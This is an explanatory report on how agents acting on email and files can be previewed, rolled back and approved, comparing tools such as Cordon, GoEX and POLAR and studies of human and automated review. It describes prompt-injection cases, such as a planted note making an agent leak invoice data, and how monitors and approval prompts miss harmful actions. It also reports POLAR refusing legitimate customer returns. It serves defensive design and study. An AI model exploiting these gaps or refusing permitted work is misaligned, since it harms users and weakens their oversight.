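When all requests were approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon and 25.6 seconds without it. When risky requests were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, mainly because some tasks ended early. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. On parts of τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within normal variation. On parts of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 100% with and without Cordon.

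The researchers tested rollback separately, using five prepared sequences in which an agent makes a bad change. They compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files in Git over 15 trials:

| Method | Median time for the rollback | Median number of differences left | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
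| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed these, but Git still failed to restore some file permissions. The completeness of Cordon's rollback matters more here than its speed, since nobody would notice a difference of a few milliseconds. Making the bad change, undoing it and checking that work could continue took a median of 179 milliseconds with Cordon, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods, because Cordon does more preparation before anything goes wrong. The prototype also copies the working folder before each command, so it would be slow with a large collection of photos.

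Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through it. If an agent uses an unsupported plugin, or a tool that makes changes without reporting them, Cordon may block the call or log it, but can't undo its effects. When a command needs the network, Cordon can limit it to approved addresses and log the traffic, but requests to those addresses presumably take effect immediately.

The agent also can't get replies to messages that are still held in an outbox. Ordering from the cheapest of three suppliers therefore takes at least two commits, one to send the requests for quotes and another to place the order, and rolling back the order won't recall the requests.

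## Email: drafts, delayed sending and undo

A shadow copy protects files because the agent never touches the originals, but an email agent works on the real mailbox on the provider's servers. Whether a user can reverse the agent's actions depends on what the provider keeps and whether anyone recorded the mailbox's earlier state.

### Which mailbox actions a user can reverse

The table sorts common actions in Gmail from easiest to hardest to reverse.

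| Action | How to reverse it | What can still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a label or archiving | Remove the label, or return the message to the inbox | Nothing, with a record of which messages changed |
| Moving to the trash | Take the message out within 30 days | The message, after 30 days |
| Permanent deletion | Ask an organisation's administrator within 25 days | The message, in a personal account |
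| Adding a forwarding rule | Delete the rule | The privacy of everything it has already forwarded |
| Sending | Not possible after the recipient's server has the message | Control over who reads it |

Even labelling can't be undone reliably without a record of what changed. Suppose an agent adds the label "Receipts" to all 400 messages from a shop, 30 of which already had it. Removing the label from all 400 would also undo the user's own filing, so the software has to save a list of the 370 messages the agent changed and remove the label only from those. Deleting a label is harder to undo, because recreating it doesn't show which messages had it before.

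Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. A Google Workspace administrator can restore permanently deleted mail for 25 days, but cannot recover deleted drafts, deleted labels or messages deleted from the spam folder.

A rule is riskier than a single action because it keeps working after the agent has stopped. Deleting a forwarding rule doesn't bring back the copies it has sent. If a filter trashes new mail and the user notices after 45 days, the messages from the first 15 days are already gone.

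### Compensating for a sent message

To deliver an email, the sender's provider passes a copy to the recipient's mail server, which the sender doesn't control. After that, the sender can only take a compensating action, such as sending a correction or a request to delete the message.

A compensating action, unlike a true reversal, leaves something changed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancelled flight. An agent can book the flight again, but the airline issues a new reservation, perhaps at a different price. The paper traces the use of compensating actions in agent systems to *Sagas* (1987), by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

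How much of the harm from a mistaken email can be repaired depends on what was in the message. If the agent gave the wrong time for a meeting, a prompt correction removes most of the harm. If it sent a stranger a password, the user can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password before anyone uses it. If it sent a stranger a medical report, the user can only ask them to delete it.

A correction is another message that the agent can get wrong. If an agent has just emailed 500 people by mistake, the software should not let it send 500 apologies without a check.

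### Drafts, queues and delays

It is much better to catch a bad message before it is sent. To allow time for this, the software can save messages as drafts, hold them in a broker's queue or delay them for a fixed time.

| Method | Who can cancel | Time available | Could the agent's credential bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft in Gmail | The user, by not sending it | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Draft in Outlook | The user, by not sending it | No fixed limit | Not if the agent has Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send |
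| Message in a broker's queue | The user, or the broker under its rules | Until the broker releases it | Not if only the broker holds the mail credential |
| Gmail's Undo Send | Whoever clicks "Undo" | 5 to 30 seconds | Possibly, by sending through the API |

The simplest option is for the agent to save a draft, which the user sees in the usual compose window before sending. But Gmail has no draft-only scope, so an agent that can save a draft there can also send it.

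An agent could also change a draft after the user has read it. Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that software can't edit the message inside a draft but can replace it. The draft keeps its identifier, but the new message gets a different one. A broker that asks the user to approve a draft should therefore record the message's identifier or a fingerprint of its text. If it recorded only the draft's identifier, it could send text that the user never saw.

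With an approval queue, the agent doesn't need permission to send. *Build a ChatGPT email plugin*, a guide from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mailboxes, recommends this design. The model proposes the recipient, subject and body, and the developer's server returns the status "pending_approval" until a person has seen the full draft and approved it. The server then sends the message.

The approval has to reach the server by a route the model can't use, because a hijacked model could fill in an "approved" argument in the tool call. An accurate status is useful too, because an agent that wrongly received "sent" might tell the user that a reply had gone out. Cordon's outbox is a queue of this kind that also traces where each message's content came from.

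Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail's Undo Send delays sending a message and cannot recall it afterwards. The delay is five seconds by default, and the user can extend it to 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Clicking "Undo" during the delay turns the message back into a draft.

Levine's instructions are for people who press "Send" in Gmail. They don't cover mail that an agent sends through the API, which may go out without a delay. Even a 30-second delay would help only someone who was watching, and it could be too short, since Yue spent three minutes on her phone trying to stop her agent.

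A broker could instead notify the user and wait an hour before sending the message automatically, but then a sleeping user's silence counts as approval. If the broker waits for explicit approval, an urgent reply may sit in the queue all night. For most people, a long delay is probably good enough for routine replies to known contacts. The broker should hold anything with an attachment or a new recipient until the user approves it.

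### Sending settings in Claude and ChatGPT

In September 2026, Claude's Gmail connector still asked for approval by default before sending, replying to or forwarding email. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes a settings page where the user can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Block".

The default has since changed for many users. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In Auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. People who want to approve every email themselves can switch to Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask". On Team and Enterprise plans, the owner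 decides whether members can let Claude send without asking.

The test results Anthropic published with the announcement are for Claude Code, its programming tool, so they don't show how well the check works on email. In Claude Code, the check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Nearly every email is irreversible and goes to someone else, so to be useful for email, the check has to determine whether the user wanted to send that message to that person.

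Blocking individual tools gives firmer control. *Gmail*, Anthropic's directory page for the Gmail connector, lists separate tools for creating a draft, sending, replying and forwarding. If a user blocks the last three, the assistant can draft emails but not send them, although the access token would still permit sending.

The same page lists tools for removing labels and unmarking spam, which reverse two of Claude's other actions. It also lists tools for trashing messages and creating filters, but none for taking messages out of the trash or deleting filters, so the user may have to do that in Gmail. Since filters keep working unattended, blocking the filter tool seems sensible for anyone who doesn't need it.

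Claude can also reach Gmail through the browser, where these connector settings may not apply. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to review Claude's work closely, or consider approving each action, when Claude sends messages in their name. The guide also prohibits Claude from permanently deleting email in any mode.

ChatGPT has four permission levels, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*:

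- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets low-risk changes go ahead, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer it, but the settings for a single app may.

OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. A user on the third level may therefore still see a prompt before an email goes out, but this isn't guaranteed.

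The confirmation prompt may not show the whole message at first. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester clicked "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow". Someone in a hurry could presumably skip that step. A safer design would show the recipient and full text next to the "Allow" button.

Mistral's agent, Work, has a stricter rule than either. It asks for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.

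### GoEX: acting first and undoing mistakes

Approval prompts require the user to judge an action in advance. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result. The GoEX system lets a model act and then lets the user undo what it did. Where undo is impossible, the system relies on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do.

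GoEX handles a request to an online service as follows:

1. It searches the user's request for the name of a service, and takes only that service's credential from a store on the user's device.
2. A language model writes code for the action or chooses a function from a list that the developer supplies.
3. GoEX looks in a table for an action that would reverse this one. If the table has none, the model writes one.
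4. GoEX runs the code in a container, which is a type of sandbox.
5. If the user asks to undo the action, GoEX runs the reversing action and records whether it worked.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reversal written by a model "gives no guarantees". They reason that, with the record in step 5, the model can be wrong about each kind of action "at most once". That may be acceptable for a label, but one failure is enough to lose an important email. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know to be reversible.

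To undo an action, an agent needs the right arguments as well as the right reversing action. For example, an agent that tries to undo sending Slack messages by deleting them also has to specify how many to delete.

GoEX can test the reversal of a file action before anyone depends on it. It copies the folder into a container, runs the action and its reversal on the copy, and checks whether the result matches the original. Depending on the action, it compares either only the file names or the full contents. Copying an entire database would take too many resources, so the model creates a small imitation database for the test.

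The same model writes the action, the reversal and the test, so if it misunderstands the task, all three can contain the same mistake. In the "Receipts" example, a reversal that removes the label from every message would pass the test if no message in the test mailbox had the label beforehand.

GoEX also offers more dependable ways to undo changes to files and databases. It can keep versions of files in Git, but only within the chosen folder. If a database supports transactions, GoEX can leave one open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that rolling back will undo the changes, but it slows the database down and may make other users wait.

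Gmail doesn't give outside software this much control. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of each email before deleting it. The user could then recover the text even after a permanent deletion, but the software would hold a second store of private mail that needs protection. A saved copy can't undo sending, so they instead rely on restricting credentials, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

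GoEX restricted credentials crudely, by looking only for a service's name in the request, so "email Sam about the Slack outage" could also give the agent access to Slack. The model saw only the location of the Slack credential, but the code it wrote ran in a container that held the credential file, where malicious code could have read it. A broker avoids this exposure by making the API call itself.

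The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the reversals worked. It also proposes two changes that only the services could make. They could offer dry runs that show the user the result of an action and ask for approval before making it final. They could also give each agent session an identifier, so that a service could find all the actions from that session and roll them back together. In a mailbox, that would let a user reverse a bad clean-up with one command, as long as the agent hadn't sent any email.

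### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

With GoEX, the user may discover only afterwards that a reversal doesn't work. POLAR looks for a way to recover before it allows the action:

1. A person who knows the service writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, if at all.
2. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR combines these notes with the current data to work out a recovery sequence, which is a list of calls that should restore the earlier state.
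3. It gives each step in the sequence a score from 0 to 1.
4. The lowest score becomes the score for the whole sequence. If this is below 0.80, or POLAR finds no complete sequence, it refuses the action.

An exact reversal scores w, the note-writer's confidence in it. A reversal that works only under a certain condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where loss represents a lasting cost such as a cancellation fee. If w is 0.95, POLAR allows an action with a loss of 0.1 (score 0.855) but blocks one with a loss of 0.2 (score 0.76). Outbound messages score 0, so a task that files ten emails and sends one also scores 0.

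Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, using simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. The table gives the average task score, from 0 to 1, without and then with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
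| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

Scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models did worse on both airline and shop tasks. Current assistants are more capable than any of these models, so the results give little reason to expect that POLAR would help them complete tasks.

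The gains may not come from the recovery sequences. In a separate set of airline tests with Qwen3-8B, the full system raised the average score by 0.080, while a version that accepted only exact reversals raised it by 0.087. The airline's notes contained no exact reversals, so this version refused almost every change. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes might score better just by making fewer changes.

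Kang and colleagues also never ran the recovery sequences, so the tests don't show whether the sequences would have worked. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled the refused actions as harmful or harmless. Of 1,745 refusals, 48% were for effects outside the system. In the shop tasks, POLAR often refused returns and exchanges, which are legitimate customer requests.

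An email assistant would have the same problem, since a rule against irreversible actions would stop it from sending anything. The scores might be more useful for deciding how to handle each action. The software could file messages immediately, keep a record so that the user can undo the filing, and queue every outgoing message.

POLAR has an alternative setting that asks the user instead of refusing. It treats words such as "yes", "sure" or "okay" in the user's last three messages as consent. An email assistant with this setting could therefore take a "sure" that answered an earlier question as consent to send an email the user had never seen. Kang and colleagues withheld the setting's comparative results because their records conflicted.

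## What human approval adds

Previewing an agent's actions protects the user only if someone rejects the bad ones. In most products, the user is the one who reads a request and presses "approve" or "deny". How many bad requests the user catches depends largely on whether they are still reading when one appears.

### When the software asks

Software can ask the user to approve every tool call, only risky calls, a whole plan, or a permission that lasts for a session. The table compares these options for a hypothetical day on which an agent makes 200 tool calls while doing 10 tasks. Of the calls, 140 only read data, 45 make changes that the user can reverse, and 15 send, share, buy or permanently delete something. The 200 calls use six permissions in total, such as reading mail and editing files.

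| What the user approves | Decisions in the day | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | Anything, once the user stops reading |
| Risky calls only | 15 | A harmful call that the software classes as safe |
| A plan for each task | 10, plus one whenever a plan changes | A step that the plan describes vaguely |
| Each permission, once per session | 6 | Any misuse of a permission already approved |

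Careful review takes time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the design that led to the most accurate decisions. At that pace, 200 decisions would take nearly two hours, and 15 would take about eight minutes. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so users turn on automatic approval. Of the 100 tasks in their tests of PAuth, 26 needed at least five calls, and the calls could include intermediate values that the user had never specified.

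Users make the fewest decisions with session permissions, but each decision covers more. In Mistral's Work, a user can click "Always allow" to approve a function for the rest of the session, according to Mistral AI. MiniScope offers a similar choice, but its simulated users still had to confirm 18 to 60% of requests.

Agents don't reliably stop even when they have seen a reason to, which is a risk if a developer instead lets them decide when to ask for approval. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. In three of its setups, agents using a DeepSeek model always opened the page containing the fact that made the action harmful, but still confirmed the action in 39 to 87% of runs.

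### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic. Most commands are routine, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

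When Claude presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. Some users presumably wanted a different approach, so this rate doesn't measure how often people notice a harmful step, but it suggests they read plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also had a research vendor test directly whether people notice dangerous commands. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

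The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product. But the decline within sessions is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue.

People who don't work in software did better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Their assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

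One group had to approve every action. A second group had to approve only the actions that a language model did not let through. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Average time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
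| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. People who reviewed every action approved only 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, because people who had set a category to "never" didn't see prompts for it.

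An approval in this study wasn't necessarily a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them probably wanted it to.

Bad actions were also much more common in Yan's study, where seven of 18 requests went too far, than in Anthropic's, which had only one per session. That gave people in Yan's study more reason to stay alert. Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's low figure may be the better guide to what a tired user would catch.

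### When fewer prompts are safer

Suppose an agent takes *n* actions, a share *p* of them are harmful, and the user catches a share *c* of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that get through is:

n × p × (1 − c)

Take the day of 200 calls and suppose that 2% of them, or four calls, are harmful. The catch rates below are invented too:

- If the user has to approve every call and catches 10% of the harmful ones, 200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.10) = 3.6 get through on average.
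- If the software asks about only 15 calls, including all four harmful ones, and the user catches 60%, 200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 1.6 get through.

A real filter will miss some harmful calls. If it sends only a share *s* of them for approval, the number that get through is n × p × (1 − s × c). With s at 75%, that is 200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.60) = 2.2, still fewer than 3.6. Prompting less often is safer whenever s × c is higher than the catch rate with constant prompts.

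Anthropic's experiment suggests that this condition isn't hard to meet. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands when they are fresh and 5% after 50 prompts, a filter that keeps them fresh has to show them only about 30% of the dangerous commands to catch as many as asking a tired user about everything. Even if the filter showed them every dangerous command, they would still miss 83%.

People don't necessarily block more unrequested actions when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's study, the model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 while still covering all seven unrequested actions, yet people blocked slightly fewer of those actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case a short study can't show the benefit of reducing them.

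Software can also make many permission prompts unnecessary by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. In an online mailbox, a record that lets the user undo the agent's filing could also reduce prompts.

### What makes a request checkable

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks normal, so a user who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

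The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
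| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design quotes the user's instruction and shows, just above the buttons, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Users still have to work out for themselves that this breaks the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design.

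The exact arguments matter most for an email. A request to "send the report to the auditor" leaves the user to guess which file and which address the agent means. Mistral advises users to verify the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click, but they can do so only if the request includes those details.

Changes to existing data are easier to check when the user sees how the data would differ afterward, rather than a description of the action. "Rename 883 photos" would have sounded right to the Cursor user who lost them, but a preview showing "1 photo renamed, 882 missing" would have revealed the problem.

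Irreversible steps should have their own approval request. If a plan files 40 emails and sends one, a single "approve" button makes it easy to overlook the email the user can't take back. Mistral tells users to consider an action done once it has reached an outside service, even if they press stop.

Trusted code should write the approval request from the recorded tool call. If the agent writes it, untrusted content can distort what the user sees. The software should then carry out exactly what the user approved, just as a broker carries out a saved list after a dry run.

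A clear summary can still mislead people if it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a design that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence. Hossain and colleagues used only correct summaries in their own study, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Automated reviewers

A program can review actions instead of a person, and fatigue doesn't affect it. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, and the rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

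As Anthropic first described it, auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A fast model check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. This makes it harder for a persuasive explanation or a planted instruction to influence the decision.

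Anthropic has published these error rates, the first three for an early version:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
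| 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with testers | 11% missed |

If email work resembled coding, an agent making 200 calls a day would have just under one wrongly blocked at the 0.4% rate, compared with 17 if the fast check were used alone.

In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded with auto mode on. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

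Critics of automated review point out that the reviewer is also a language model, so it may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's analysis of the early version gives this some support. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the agent and the reviewer can both misread the request that way.

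Vague requests seem to be especially hard for automated review. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets Claude edit files in the project folder without a check.

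Adding human approval might not help much. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the ones it missed were apparently hard for people to spot too.

A reviewer that works differently from the agent may add more. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces data as Cordon does, then compares each proposed action with the user's instruction. It checks actions without calling a language model. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the researchers used it to block actions, one agent did something harmful in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52.

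However, when some records were missing, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86% with complete records.

People know better than any reviewer what they want. The model in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions, but only the participants could decide whether they wanted the $12 travel insurance. Automated checks could therefore block clear violations and leave the decision to the user when the instruction is unclear or evidence is missing. Anthropic's auto mode prompts the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

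### When Muse and Dots ask

Muse, Meta's personal agent, combines automated review with human approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that each user decides how much access the agent gets. A separate system, Sentinel, then allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports only that these actions "can require explicit approval", so users should check the settings before assuming every email will trigger a prompt.

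OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, also need the user's approval for some actions. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists an FAQ on when they need it and a guide to reviewing and approving purchases in ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's four permission levels for connected apps apply to ChatGPT in general, and Dots may have their own rules. When ChatGPT Work sends text messages through a Mac, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients, according to OpenAI. This is stricter than a general permission to send.

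Some users would rather write their own email than check an agent's. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) says he lets Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Duet manage his inbox but turns down every reply they draft. He wants to know what goes out in his name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.
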